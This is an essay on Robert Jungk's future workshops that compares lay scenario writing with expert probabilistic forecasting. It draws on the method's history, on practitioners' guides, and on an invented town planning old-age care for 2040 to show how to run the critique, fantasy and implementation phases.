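# Future workshops and scenario writing with lay groups, and what they add to expert forecasting

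## Scenarios, forecasts and the origins of the future workshop

A future workshop (in German, *Zukunftswerkstatt*) is a facilitated meeting in which a group of people criticise some part of their present situation, imagine how it ought to be, and then work out steps towards that. Robert Jungk (1913–1994), a Berlin-born journalist who wrote about science and the future, devised it with his former student Norbert Müllert. Citizens' campaigns took it up first, and schools, companies and local councils use it today. Participants usually have no professional knowledge of the subject and come because it affects their lives.

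Governments and firms that want to know about the future seldom ask lay groups. They ask specialists, or people with practice in estimating probabilities, who give them numerical forecasts. Participants in a future workshop produce complaints, wishes and plans, which can be developed into scenarios with further work. It is hard to say whether these scenarios add anything to the forecasts without first distinguishing the two, which people often confuse.

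### Two answers to one question

A scenario is a written account of one possible future and how it came about, with no claim that it will happen. A forecast is a probability or a number for an outcome that somebody can later check.

An invented case will serve as the worked example from here on. A town has one general practice left, and both of its doctors are near retirement. The town invites 24 residents to a future workshop on medical care. The question is whether people will still be able to see a doctor there in 2036.

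A forecaster might answer, "There is a 35% probability that on 1 March 2036 no general practitioner will see patients in person within the town boundary."

A group of residents might answer like this. In 2031 one of the two doctors retires and nobody applies for the post. The other leaves a year later, and the council lets the surgery to a nurse-led clinic where patients see the doctor by video. Some older patients dislike the video appointments and start riding to the next town in the pharmacy's delivery van, which has four spare seats. By 2036 the van runs to a timetable, and the council is arguing about who should insure it.

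In March 2036 anyone with a list of surgeries can check the forecast. If the town has no doctor, the forecaster gave a 35% chance to something that happened. We can learn little from that alone, since events with a 35% chance often happen. But if the same person has made a hundred other forecasts, a scoring rule such as the Brier score can turn the whole record into a single figure.

Nobody can check the residents' story of the van against the outcome in this way, because they gave it no probability and did not write down what would count as its coming true. If the van exists in 2036 but carries shoppers, for example, it will be unclear whether they were right.

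The story would also make a poor prediction even if they had given a probability, because it combines about six events: a retirement with no applicant, a second departure, the nurse-led clinic, the doctor on the screen, the rides in the van and the timetable. Suppose each has a 70% chance once the ones before it have happened. The chance of the whole story is then 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. Every added detail lowers that chance, while making the story easier to picture and argue about. A good scenario will therefore almost always fail as a prediction. The council might even read it, advertise for a doctor five years early and prevent the whole thing, which the residents would rightly count as a success.

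Forecasts can be as bold as stories. *Zukunftsforscher in Anführungszeichen* (Eberspächer, 2011), a study of Jungk's career, recounts how researchers at the chemical company DuPont showed him charts around 1950 predicting that a luminous building material would make lamps superfluous from 2010. People still bought lamps after 2010, and we can tell that the forecast was wrong because it specified a date and an outcome. Scenarios serve a different purpose. SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026), an account of a scenario workshop that this Berlin research cluster helped to organise in May 2026, describes them as "trial chapters of the future".

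### Foresight, lay participants, expert forecasting, calibration

Foresight is organised thinking about several possible futures in order to prepare for them or shape them. It uses both scenarios and forecasts, and a future workshop is one way of doing it.

A lay participant is someone the organisers invite for their experience as a citizen, user or resident, not for professional knowledge of the subject. The term describes a role in a particular meeting, so a retired cardiologist is a lay participant in a workshop on buses but hard to classify in one on medical care. Such cases are common. The 17 people at the Berlin workshop on artificial intelligence included the head of AI at a Bavarian company and a retired IT specialist, so we can learn only a little from its results about what lay groups do.

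Expert forecasting means forecasting by subject specialists, or by people with a proven record of accuracy whatever their subject. The term covers both a professor with no forecasting record and a librarian who has beaten the specialists on two hundred questions, which is one reason why comparing experts with lay people is less straightforward than it sounds.

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur. This differs from being right often. In the 1952 book that made his name, *Die Zukunft hat schon begonnen* ("The future has already begun"), Jungk wrote admiringly of an electrical engineer whose predictions had come true in 76% of cases and partly true in the other 24%. Eberspächer cites the figure as a sign of how much Jungk then expected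 of forecasters. This hit rate does not measure calibration, because the engineer gave no probabilities. It is also unclear who decided what counted as "partly" true.

### From Sicily to the handbook

Jungk came to the future workshop through his campaigns against nuclear weapons, from the 1950s on, and later against nuclear power. He wrote one of his books on the subject "in fear and indignation", a phrase quoted by the Robert-Jungk-Bibliothek in Salzburg. According to Bayer (2026), in *Transformatives Lernen durch die Methode „Zukunftswerkstatt“ nach Robert Jungk*, Jungk noticed that people in the movement tended to criticise at length what was wrong and then get stuck.

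In 1954 Jungk travelled to Palermo to interview Danilo Dolci, a social reformer who was on hunger strike to draw attention to the Mafia's oppression of Sicilian peasants. He told the story in a 1992 interview, part of which appears in sowi-online's *Zukunftswerkstatt*, a guide for teachers. During the strike, which lasted almost three weeks, local day labourers and farm workers kept coming to see Dolci. He asked them how they would like things to be, and what life would look like if the Mafia were not holding them down. Jungk was struck by how quickly they began to talk and by their daring to invent something. He concluded that other people could do the same, and assumed that it would be easier for the educated. He later decided the opposite, that people weighed down with culture find it harder to reach their own imagination than people who know less.

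That is a large conclusion to draw from one encounter, and Jungk's own later experience complicates it. In Vienna, in the 1960s and 1970s, he stopped people in the street and asked what they hoped for from the future, and they named a new car, a bigger flat or a washing machine. Schwendinger (2012), who had the story from the head of the Jungk library, writes in *Zukunftswerkstätten* that these interviews prompted Jungk to look for a method. In 1967 Jungk told an American audience that most people, asked point-blank about the future, "can produce only clichés". He thought they had lost the habit of answering such questions because nobody had asked them for so long, and that patient questions and serious listening could revive it.

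The founder of the method believed that ordinary people could develop original ideas about the future in a group, with help, not that they already had such ideas. Any test of whether lay scenarios are more varied than expert ones is therefore a test of the facilitation at least as much as of the people.

For the future workshop, Robert Jungk drew on the physicist Dennis Gabor's idea that people might invent a future instead of waiting for it, and on Alex Osborn's brainstorming practice of collecting ideas before judging them. He had already tried a cruder version in print in 1958, when he wrote a column for the magazine *Kristall* asking readers for their own plans for a better future. Hundreds of letters arrived, and he meant to build an archive from them.

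The future workshop began as an experiment in 1967 and took shape in the 1970s, though sources date it differently. The Robert-Jungk-Bibliothek's *Future Workshops* puts the start in the early 1960s, and a second teaching guide on sowi-online puts it in the 1970s. Two working papers from the library's own series give more exact dates. Eberspächer, who went through Jungk's unpublished papers, writes that Jungk experimented with workshops from 1967 and cited them in public in November 1968, at a discussion forum called the Bergedorfer Gespräch. Schwendinger lists the first articles, from 1972 and 1973, and describes a decade of trial and revision. The early-1960s date fits Jungk's small Institute for Questions of the Future in Vienna, for which he won state money in 1964, better than it fits any workshop that Eberspächer or Schwendinger describes.

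Jungk's 1973 account of the future workshop has four stages, and his 1978 account adds a fifth, in which the group tries out its idea in real life as a "social experiment". *Zukunftswerkstätten*, the handbook he and Müllert published in 1981, has three core phases (critique, fantasy and implementation), with preparation before them and follow-up after. An English edition, *Future Workshops: How to Create Desirable Futures*, came out in London in 1987. Jungk gave Müllert much of the credit for turning the idea into a usable method. Walter Spielmann, who ran the Jungk library, told Schwendinger that without Müllert the method would probably never have appeared in a book in such a clearly structured form.

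### Jungk's case against leaving the future to experts

For most of the 1960s Jungk was a leading promoter of expert study of the future. He co-edited a book series on it, helped to found institutes and societies for it, and taught it at the Technical University in Berlin from 1968. In 1965 he wrote that by 1985 researchers, with billions of facts to work from, could offer very exact hypotheses about the future.

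Robert Jungk's first concern was who controlled research on the future. In the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *The Need for Social Invention* (1967), the record of a discussion at an American think tank, he argued that serious research was so expensive that governments, armed forces and large companies had done nearly all of it. This was "creating a dangerous monopoly", because smaller groups could not argue with the results on equal terms. At that point he wanted more experts with different employers, working in look-out groups attached to trade unions, universities and parliaments, whose findings any citizen could consult. A postscript he wrote with the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung, summarised in the Ideas Bank's *60 Key Works*, warned against "the monopoly of power groups served by experts".

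Hallock Hoffman, one of the Center's staff, immediately asked what would stop a civilian version of the RAND Corporation, the research institute that served the American military, from carrying over RAND's assumptions. Jungk conceded the point, and acknowledged that even several civilian RANDs might leave an intellectual elite imposing its picture of the future on everyone else. I think this exchange contains the real argument for the workshop, which is that if the bias comes from who imagines the future, hiring more people of the same sort won't remove it.

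By the mid-1970s Jungk had also lost faith in prediction. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that if human knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will only find out tomorrow. In 1969 the philosopher Hermann Lübbe used this argument against the futurists. He said that the faster science moves, the less we can know about the future, and that their discipline was a way of compensating for this. Eberspächer thinks Jungk's published reply didn't really answer Lübbe. Over the next few years Jungk accepted much of the criticism, and in 1974 he told an audience that exact predictions were impossible.

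In their handbook, Jungk and Müllert wrote that long-range planning had stayed with a small and influential elite that shapes the future to suit its own values and interests, without effective control by anyone else. The Robert-Jungk-Bibliothek's *Some Key Theses of Robert Jungk’s Work* summarises his view that the future is too important to leave to policy makers and experts, many of them self-proclaimed. Jungk also argued that everyday experience makes each person at least as competent as the experts in some areas of life.

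The argument about power seems strong. Professional forecasters choose which futures get described, and residents have as much right as anyone to say which ones they want. The argument from Popper supports less than Jungk claimed. It rules out predicting discoveries, but not predicting that two doctors in their sixties will stop work within ten years, and Lübbe himself allowed for short-range forecasts in limited technical fields. None of this gives a reason to think that lay people would estimate probabilities better than specialists do. In 1967 Jungk compared people who plan a better world without scientific tools to people who insist on using the naked eye in an age of telescopes. In the same discussion he asked for studies comparing the predictions of fifty years earlier with what had happened, and said that almost none existed.

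### What later methods changed

Krzewińska and Dzimińska (2025) report in *Evaluation of a University Project Using the Future Workshop Method* that the workshop spread first in the German-speaking countries, Sweden and Denmark. Its early users were activists. Today organisations, institutions and municipalities use it to develop a shared vision. Spielmann thinks it has become less political, with groups now looking for practical improvements to their daily situation rather than questioning who holds power.

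In Scandinavia, future workshops became linked to a movement, begun in the 1970s, to give workers a say in the computer systems their employers were buying. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the Danish researchers Finn Kensing and Kim Halskov Madsen brought the workshops into systems design and combined them with metaphor exercises, in which staff described their workplace as if it were something else. The participants were now the future users of a particular system, the subject was the office rather than society, and the result had to be something a programmer could build.

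The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that the government set up in 1986 to involve citizens in decisions about technology, changed the order of work by having the scenarios written before its scenario workshops. *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* describes how each scenario shows a different way of solving a recognised local problem, and how citizens, policy makers, business people and experts then discuss the scenarios. Involve's *Future workshop*, a British guide to the method, gives 15 to 25 participants for a future workshop, ideally people whom the problem affects directly and who can do something about it. For a scenario workshop it gives 25 to 30, including officials and experts. The Danish format brings residents and decision makers together, which ought to help the results get used outside the workshop, but whoever drafts the scenarios largely fixes their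 range before any resident speaks.

Marvin Weisbord and Sandra Janoff developed Future Search in the United States from an earlier kind of planning conference rather than from Jungk's future workshop, though German facilitators offer both. Future Search brings together some sixty to eighty people from every part of an organisation or community, including those in charge, and asks them to find common ground and set their disagreements aside. This suits a group that has to act together afterwards, but it is a poor way to collect different futures because the procedure filters out the unusual ones.

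Online scenario surveys ask each respondent to write or rate a short account of the future alone, at a screen. They can include far more people than would fit in a hall, which appeals to those who share Jungk's worry. *Our futures by the people for the people*, a guide to participatory methods, argues for involving many more people as a counterweight to "elite futurism". But survey respondents don't discuss their ideas with each other. If Jungk was right that people asked about the future without any preparation tend to mention things like washing machines, these surveys will collect many answers of that kind.

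### The expert line from Herman Kahn

The kind of scenario planning that ministries and large companies use has a different origin. SCRIPTS traces it to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who worked at RAND in the 1950s. Kahn wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might start and what might follow, so that officers and officials would think about things they preferred to avoid. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the technique into business around 1970.

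A few analysts wrote Kahn's scenarios for someone with a decision to make, to explore what might happen and what that person would do then. In a future workshop, participants start from what annoys them, say what they want instead, and end up with the plan themselves. Futurists call scenarios of what may happen exploratory, and scenarios of what ought to happen normative. A reader can fault an exploratory scenario for a weak causal step, but a normative scenario with the same weakness can still serve its purpose if it gets people to act.

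The two approaches came into conflict early. In 1968 the editor Claus Koch published an attack on futurology, with Kahn as its main target. He argued that futurology could not free social imagination because it would not expose the power that suppressed that imagination. Jungk had this essay in mind when he spoke in favour of his workshops that November.

These traditions have since merged. The Berlin workshop of 2026 used Kahn's scenario method with a mixed set of participants, who split into three groups to write a dystopia, a utopia and something in between. Everything had to be plausible and concrete. The utopia was the hardest to write. Isabella Hermann, one of the coaches, said that the mind slides much faster towards some hidden authoritarian system, and her group had to imagine breaking up monopolies and introducing a basic income before it could picture anything pleasant. In the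 closing discussion, a participant remarked that people's worldviews strongly shape the causes and effects they project into the future.

### Three claims to test

Enthusiasm for the future workshop is much stronger than the evidence for it. According to sowi-online's second guide, most publications on the method are reports by practitioners. The one comprehensive study the guide names, by Claudia Stracke-Baumann in 2008, uses interviews with people who commission and run workshops to examine what makes the results last. Bayer, who works at the Jungk library and likes the method, reports that no scientific studies show whether, or under what conditions, it produces the deeper learning that facilitators see in it. The claims that follow therefore warrant caution.

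Lay scenarios are more varied than those of experts. Variety here means how many distinct topics a set of scenarios covers, and how evenly. Holzinger (2016), in *Zukunftswerkstatt Zukunftskonferenz Open Space*, gives the usual reasoning that more people have more ideas and bring more points of view, and so a better picture of reality. This reasoning supports larger and more mixed groups, but it would apply equally to a group of experts from different fields.

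Jungk cared most about the claim that lay scenarios are more useful, by which he meant useful to the participants themselves. A town council or a forecasting team may want something quite different from the same document, so testing the claim requires specifying who will use the scenarios.

Jungk did not argue that lay groups are better calibrated than experts, and after 1974 he would have seen little point in doing so. The claim is open to doubt, because the 24 residents will have spent hours picturing the town they want, which may make that town seem likelier than it is. But a resident may also know something that would improve the forecast, for example that the younger doctor has just put her house up for sale.

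## Preparing and running the three phases

The question about the two doctors suits a forecaster, but it gives a workshop too little to do, since residents could be finished once they had complained about the surgery and wished for a new doctor. The example from here on is therefore a larger one, a river town of 60,000 people whose council invites 24 residents to work out how the town should care for people in old age in 2040. They sit at six tables of four. Everything about the town is invented, including the cards and the votes.

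### Framing the question

According to Bayer, the facilitator and the client first settle the question and the target group. The subject can be as small as the design of a new building or as large as a sustainable economic system. In *Digital Future Workshops*, Weh, Kinne and Popp (2025) include both "The future of the world and mankind" and "Future visions of public transport in rural Lower Saxony" in a list of possible titles and ask readers which appeal to them. With the second title, people can at least see what they might complain about.

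Old-age care in one town is a subject of about the right size, because nearly everyone has some experience of it through a parent, a neighbour or their own health. The critique phase needs neither predictions ("How will the town care for people in 2040?") nor wishes ("How should it?"), so facilitators usually prepare a separate prompt for each phase. For critique, HIIG's *Criticise your utopia*, a manual from a Berlin institute for internet research, suggests asking what bothers people, what they fear and what makes them angry, and then why. The Demokratiezentrum's 2025 training guide has small groups work on both criticism and the future they expect in the opening phase. Including expectations is useful here because residents who only criticise today's home help haven't yet said anything about 2040.

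The council also has to decide what it is willing to change. BLK's *Demokratiebaustein Zukunftswerkstatt*, written for a German programme on democracy in schools, urges organisers to make clear how much room for action participants have, and not to launch ideas that never had a chance. But starting the day with a list of what the council cannot do would stop people imagining anything else. The invented council therefore promises at the start to answer every proposal in writing, and waits until the afternoon to hand over the list of its powers, which cover building land, buses and a small grants budget, but not pensions or care insurance.

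### Choosing participants

It isn't obvious whom a question about care in 2040 affects, so the workshop needs participants of different ages. A woman of 84 with a home help knows the present system best, but most of the people who will need care in 2040 are in their sixties and seventies now. Those who will look after them or pay for their care may be 35 now.

Organisers can open the workshop to everyone or invite selected people. Freistaat Sachsen's *Steckbrief Zukunftswerkstatt*, a fact sheet from the government of Saxony, allows either. An open invitation is cheap, and everyone who answers it wants to be there, which matters because the method expects participants to carry out the result themselves. But the people who answer a notice about old-age care have a free Saturday and probably a grievance. The workshop will miss people with the same grievance who can't get away, such as a man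 who can't leave his wife alone for an hour.

A random draw from the population register reaches people who would never read the notice, but most of those invited will decline. If one in 25 accepts, the council must send 600 letters to fill 24 seats, and those who accept are again self-selected. A small draw can also miss whole groups. If 4% of residents look after a relative with dementia, the chance that 24 people drawn at random include none of them is 0.96^24, or about 38%.

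Krzewińska and Dzimińska evaluated a pilot project at their university with 14 members of the project team, because they needed people who knew from the inside how it had gone. This makes sense for an evaluation, but it would be a poor way to find out whether lay groups see things that insiders miss.

The invented town fills twelve seats by lot. It recruits the other twelve people through a day centre, a relatives' support group and a language café, and pays for someone to sit with their relatives on the day. This mixture should produce a wide range of complaints, but the 24 are not a representative sample of the town, so the council can't treat their votes as an opinion poll.

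### Experts in the room or outside it

An expert in the group can supply facts and stop people from spending an hour on something the law forbids. But a resident whose mother lives in a care home is unlikely to criticise the home in front of its manager. *Co-creating support for adolescents with long-lasting pain* used separate workshops for the adolescents, the parents and the professionals, so that differences in power would matter less and people could talk without fear of judgement. *Finding Solutions to Addressing Inequalities in Dementia Diagnosis and Care*, a consultation at seven sites in the UK, held some workshops that mixed people with dementia, unpaid carers and professionals, and others that concentrated on one group or theme, such as the care workforce.

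Bayer's advice for school classes is partly the opposite. She advises against running a workshop for pupils without an adult they trust, because they talk more readily about worries and wishes when one is there. The effect of a person's presence seems to depend on whether that person can make trouble for the speaker afterwards. Only the pupils know whether their class teacher is a protector or a threat. These are practitioners' arguments about their own designs, and none of them ran the same workshop with and without experts and compared the results.

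Organisers can also bring in the experts late. Marie von Meyer-Höfer and Peter Elsasser (2022), writing for the Thünen Institute, a German federal research body, place qualified experts in the realisation phase and recommend that a core group of participants stay through all the phases. The invented town follows this advice, and a nursing manager, a housing planner and someone from the council's finance office arrive at two in the afternoon. This order also helps anyone who wants to compare lay scenarios with expert ones, because if an expert helps to fill in the first cards, the lay scenarios will already include expert views.

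### Group size, length and briefing

Bayer gives a maximum of 20 to 25 participants, with two facilitators. Weh and colleagues give a range of 5 to 20, with one facilitator for every five to seven participants, so a group of 24 would need at least four. They quote rates from €1,000 a day for each professional, so the two extra facilitators would add at least €2,000 a day. The town hires two facilitators and trains two librarians to help at the tables.

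Experiments support the use of small tables. Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000), in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, found that talk in groups of five resembles dialogue. *Dialogue vs Monologue*, the University of Glasgow's summary of the experiments, reports that people in the small groups took shorter turns, interrupted more, and were influenced most by those they interacted with, while in groups of ten the dominant speaker had the most influence. The experiments studied discussion, so they provide little evidence about silent card-writing, and future workshops involve plenty of both. If table neighbours influence each other this much, it also matters who they are. In Bremen, Hasselmann and Bartling (1999), in *Sie verleihen jedes Mal Flügel*, an article on workshops for addiction prevention, recommend forming new small groups each time.

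Future workshops have become shorter. Schwendinger reports that Jungk and Müllert thought three days ideal, and that half a day to two days is now normal. Bayer gives a range of four hours to several days, but says that workshops of several days hardly happen any more for lack of time and money, and that one with any depth takes about a day. Health researchers often allow only two hours, which leaves forty minutes for each phase if divided equally. *Co-creating a process of user involvement and shared decision-making*, about social services, explains that the caregivers had busy schedules and that more than two hours would have been too demanding for the service users. Krzewińska and Dzimińska held two sessions of about four and a half hours, six months apart, so that participants could gather more experience between criticising and planning.

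The invented town books one Saturday from nine to five, with long breaks and a room to lie down in. It keeps a second Saturday free for writing scenarios, which the classical method does not include time for.

Participants need some introduction to the subject. Bayer wants it to be short and to clarify the terms in the question. It must not become a lecture, because the workshop is supposed to draw on what the participants know, and people who have just heard a lecture are likely to repeat its contents. Holzinger distinguishes three kinds of communication by purpose: a lecture delivers concentrated information, a discussion weighs positions, and brainstorming captures the variety of opinions and ideas.

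Too little briefing also harms a workshop, as Bayer found when she ran future workshops on climate protection in several schools in 2023 and 2024. Pupils can draw on their own experience to discuss everyday school life, but they needed some basic knowledge of climate protection before they could name a problem. To avoid a lecture on the day, the classes attended a separate workshop on the climate crisis about a week earlier. By the time of the future workshop, pupils had forgotten much of what they had learned or become unsure of it. Bayer therefore used the introduction to go back over their open questions, which was enough to get them into the subject without the facilitator setting the agenda.

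Other organisers have given participants different amounts of prepared material. The dementia consultation opened each session with a brief talk on existing evidence about inequalities, then asked the participants at each table how to achieve equity. This makes it hard to tell which of their points came from the talk. For *Development of an mHealth App for Patients With Psoriasis Undergoing Biological Treatment*, the researchers laid out written findings and photographs from their own fieldwork, let participants pick the criticisms that fitted best, and encouraged them to add others. This saves time in a two-hour session, but the critique then starts from what the researchers had noticed.

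The invented council posts a single page a week before the workshop. It explains who provides care in the town now, who pays, and what terms such as "day care" mean. It leaves out projections, such as the number of over-80s in 2040, because they would shape residents' expectations before anyone had spoken. The finance officer brings that figure in the afternoon.

### Three rules

A future workshop has few rules, and facilitators usually put them on the wall. Bayer gives a reason for each.

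The principle "everything matters" applies especially to brainstorming, where the group collects whatever people associate with the question, without reservation. Participants also learn from it that their own views are valuable to the process.

"Everyone gets to speak" keeps the workshop from hearing only those who are louder or stand higher in some hierarchy.

Recording everything is mainly useful after the workshop. The group often comes up with more project ideas than it can carry out at once, and a full record lets it return to the others later.

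The rules conflict with the timetable. Bayer admits that the facilitator sometimes has to cut off a stimulating debate to get through the phases. The rule that "everything matters" also conflicts with the vote, which drops most of what the group has collected and leaves it only in the record. The record is therefore more useful for scenario writing than the winning project, because most of the unusual ideas lose the vote.

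Jungk called the facilitator a midwife, who encourages the participants but adds no content. According to Saxony's fact sheet, facilitators should be external and neutral. In the invented town, this rules out the head of the social services department, who had offered to facilitate.

### Critique

Walter Spielmann of the Jungk library likes to begin with what has gone well, because a group that starts with complaints may suffer a "collective knockout". The 24 residents therefore spend ten minutes naming things in the town that already make old age easier, such as the day centre, the pharmacist and the benches along the river.

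Then each person silently writes complaints on cards, working alone and putting one point on each card. Weh and colleagues suggest three to six cards per person. In the version Schwendinger describes, people also speak their criticism aloud for about thirty seconds each, without discussion. A round of 24 people then takes twelve minutes. At five minutes each, it would take two hours and the group would hear fewer complaints. Hasselmann and Bartling allow brief clarifying questions and insist on keywords instead of speeches, so that less articulate people can join in from the start. All the complaints go up on the wall, where one can prompt another.

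Jungk and Müllert offer two ways to narrow the collected statements. Participants can mark the most important ones with sticky dots, or the group can sort all the cards under headings and write a central criticism for each heading. Dots show what people care about most, while sorting keeps all the cards but depends on who chooses the headings. Many facilitators do both. In Bayer's version, each participant distributes three or more dots, and two to four problem areas receive the most.

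The 24 residents write 96 cards, sort them on the floor, and argue a little about the headings. Each resident then gets three dots.

| Heading | One of the cards | Cards | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms and offices | "Fourteen pages to get a handrail" | 19 | 9 |
| Carers come and go | "Mum has had eleven carers since January" | 17 | 16 |
| Families on their own | "I haven't slept through since March" | 14 | 17 |
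| Cost | "The home costs twice my pension" | 13 | 10 |
| Loneliness | "Nobody rings" | 12 | 11 |
| Getting about | "Last bus at six" | 9 | 5 |
| The river | "The home's ground floor floods" | 4 | 3 |
| Language | "Dad has forgotten his German" | 3 | 1 |
| Unsorted | "Everything is going downhill" | 5 | 0 |

Forms and offices drew the most cards but came fifth in the vote. Dealing with them annoys everyone, but few people think it is the worst thing about growing old. If one resident had moved one dot from cost to forms, forms would have gone forward instead. The dots already on the wall also influence people who vote later, so the facilitators ask everyone to write down their three choices before anybody gets up.

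The vote measures what matters to the participants, not how likely anything is. The flood card got three dots, but a hydrologist might consider it the most important one.

The vote makes the scenarios less varied because it sends the groups to the subjects most people already have in mind, which a panel of experts would probably have listed too. In the invented example, the facilitators take the four headings with the most dots and assign two tables to families and one to each of the other three. They let the sixth table pick any card it likes, and it picks the flood.

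### Fantasy

The groups begin by turning each chosen complaint into its opposite. The *Methodenpool*, the University of Cologne's online collection of teaching methods, gives the example of a pupil who complains that the class only ever talks about its problems in twos and threes. The positive version is that the whole class discusses its conflicts together to solve them. This can be difficult to do. In a seminar at the university, a group that had complained that student life was too stressful didn't know whether "student life is not stressful" counted as positive or whether it had to be "student life is brilliant". The seminar leader told them that no exact definition exists, and that the point was to take one step out of negative thinking. "Student life is not stressful" still describes the old problem, and it doesn't give people anything to picture when they start inventing a future.

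At one of the invented tables, participants first turn "I haven't slept through since March" into "Carers get enough sleep". After some pushing, they change it to "On Tuesdays and Fridays I go dancing, and I don't look at my phone."

The facilitator then leads a loosening exercise, often a piece of guided imagination in which the group pictures the future in concrete detail. Next, the group at each table develops its utopia as a story, a picture, a model or a short play. Weh and colleagues allow 50 to 60 minutes for this in a one-day workshop. Facilitators ban what the German handbooks call killer phrases, such as "far too expensive" or "that's never been done". The *Methodenpool* explains that participants find it easier to fantasise when they know they can raise their objections in the next phase.

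The *Methodenpool*'s main example, a class of special-school pupils, shows why banning criticism in the fantasy phase is useful. The sixth-graders were about to get a new teacher and had used dots to mark what they disliked about the past year, including getting up too early. They struggled with the fantasy phase until someone compared it with science fiction. Then they invented a bed that drives its owner to school in the morning, stays there through lessons and drives home again. In the implementation phase, this became a plan to ask the new teacher whether school could start later than 7:45 twice a week. If an adult had objected that beds have no engine, the class might never have got to the timetable.

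Weh and colleagues tell facilitators that, during the fantasy phase, how the problems came to be solved "does not matter for the moment". A scenario needs that explanation, however, so the group ends the phase with at most half a scenario. It has pictured dancing on Tuesdays in 2040, but no one has yet said who sits with the husband, who pays the sitter, or in what year the arrangement began.

At the end, the groups present their utopias, and the others write down whatever strikes them. Participants may again distribute dots, this time on the ideas they find most interesting or exciting. Choosing ideas this way is better for variety than choosing them by importance.

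### Implementation

Participants can now raise objections again. They check whether someone has already carried out the idea, whether comparable projects exist, and what could get in the way. If the ideas are very strange, Weh and colleagues add a translation step and ask what each might mean in the present. In their example, a "dolphin hyperloop" for public transport could stand for more animal-friendly cities or for cleaner transport. They also advise keeping up to a third of the total time for this phase, when people are most tired.

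Each group then makes a plan. In the psoriasis workshop, participants began their sentences with "What if...?" in the fantasy phase and with "We do that by..." in this one. Spielmann uses a grid that sorts ideas by urgency (must, should, can) and by time (short term is within a year, medium term up to two years, long term up to five). Participants then work out who does what, with whom and by when. In HIIG's manual, participants question how realistic and effective each other's proposed measures are.

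The plans are usually much smaller than the problems. In 2009 the Jungk library ran a workshop on the integration of migrants for the province of Salzburg. It had 50 participants, so the facilitators split them into a group on young people (28) and one on adults (22). The youth group complained that local and immigrant young people kept apart out of prejudice, that immigrant parents often lacked information about schools, and that poor German held pupils back. On schooling, they ended with two projects, a box of stories in several languages for lessons and a series of streetball tournaments. Both are sensible, and a group can start on them the following week, which is what Jungk wanted, but we can't learn much from them about what Salzburg might be like in 2040.

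Spielmann's grid has the same limit. If the invented town holds its workshop in 2027, "long term" ends in 2032, eight years before the 2040 date in the town's question. The facilitators therefore give each table a strip of paper marked with the years to 2040 and ask for at least four events on it, including one that nobody in the town controls. The classical method does not include this step, but without it the forecasters would receive only a list of projects.

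Groups then choose a project, which raises the question of agreement. Spielmann says a workshop depends on the power of the group rather than on any individual's opinion. *Designing an ICT self-management service*, a study with people who have type 2 diabetes, describes a discussion to establish common ground even before the first vote. For scenario writing, seeking common ground has the same drawback as Future Search.

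The two invented tables on families illustrate this. In one table's utopia, the town pays relatives a wage for care, and employers hold their jobs open. In the other's, nobody looks after a parent unless they want to, because every district has a house with paid staff. Merging the two would give something like "better support for families", which no one could dispute or test. So the 24 participants vote for one common project, a rota of paid evening sitters, and the facilitators record both utopias in full with the names of those who preferred each. A forecaster can learn from the disagreement that the town could go either way on this question.

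### How workshops go wrong

A dominant speaker's influence is easiest to notice in the cards and dots on the wall, when cards from one table share a phrase or all four people at a table have put their dots in the same place. Having participants write before they talk helps, as does reseating them between phases. Creative exercises are not a reliable solution, since Weh and colleagues warn that drawing together can also favour dominant people over sensitive ones.

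Wish lists are harder to catch because everyone is happy with them. Participants write cards such as "more staff", "more money" and "more respect". HIIG's "why?" is the right tool here, and facilitators may have to use it several times. Asking why a group wants more staff might reveal that carers leave after three months because they work from six to nine and again from five to eight, with no pay for the hours between. That unpaid gap is more useful than "more staff" because a council can change it, participants can build a scenario around it and a forecaster can look up how many services still have it.

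In a related failure that Involve reports for scenario workshops, participants focus on one side of a subject, such as technology, and don't think through the social, economic and political effects. For example, a group might spend a whole afternoon designing a care robot without asking who would repair it.

Participants may fall silent or joke because they know too little about the subject or because they are afraid. In one of Bayer's school workshops, the pupils were reluctant to criticise the school and made fun of the exercise until the teacher encouraged them to go on. A more serious exchange followed. Bayer writes that without trust, criticism stays superficial and does little to motivate anyone.

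Experience can hinder participants as much as ignorance can. When Bayer worked with practising teachers on establishing climate education in schools, their long history of trouble with bureaucracy weighed on the whole process. Trainee teachers, by contrast, may design projects that schools could hardly carry out. When an idea looks too big, Bayer suggests planning a preliminary step towards it, such as an information event. Similarly, the invented town's care workers will probably think change less likely than its thirty-year-olds do. This matters for forecasting because the workshop gives no way to tell which group is right.

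The most common disappointment comes after the workshop, when nothing happens. Hasselmann and Bartling ask their groups after six months or a year what has become of the projects. They report being repeatedly surprised by how much the young people carry out, including a café they ran themselves, though some results come to nothing. They recommend continued support from adults, because children don't know how to get a project through the institutions. Residents of a town often don't know either, so the council in the invented example has fixed the date of its written reply before the workshop begins, and the two librarians have agreed to answer the phone until then.

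## Guiding participants to imagine a future

In the fantasy phase, after turning a complaint into its opposite, facilitators often spend fifteen minutes on guided imagination. The facilitator guides participants through an ordinary day in a named year, asking what they notice. Participants write down what they saw before discussing it. They then work back from that day to the present to explain how such a world came about, which the classical fantasy phase does not ask them to do.

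But a person who shuts their eyes and sees 2040 may be seeing a film.

### Polak, Boulding and Ziegler

This form of guided imagination owes more to the peace movement than to Jungk. In the summer of 1963, a group of economists spent a week in Denmark at a seminar on images of a disarmed world. Boulding (1977) recalls in *A Disarmed World* that they produced a great deal of analysis, "but not one word about what the future would look like".

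In the 1950s Elise Boulding, a sociologist and Quaker, translated *The Image of the Future* by Fred Polak, a Dutch sociologist who had spent years of the German occupation in hiding because he was Jewish. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Polak, Fred*, he argued that positive images of the future preceded, accompanied and guided every great transformation of Western society from classical Greece to the rise of parliamentary democracy, and that a society without such images declines.

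The evidence for this thesis is weaker than its influence suggests. *The Nature of True Freedom III*, an essay on shared images of the future, quotes Polak as saying that the rise and fall of images "precedes or accompanies the rise and fall of cultures". If the images only accompany the rise, prosperity may be causing the optimism. A historian who knows how each period ended can also easily find images to match.

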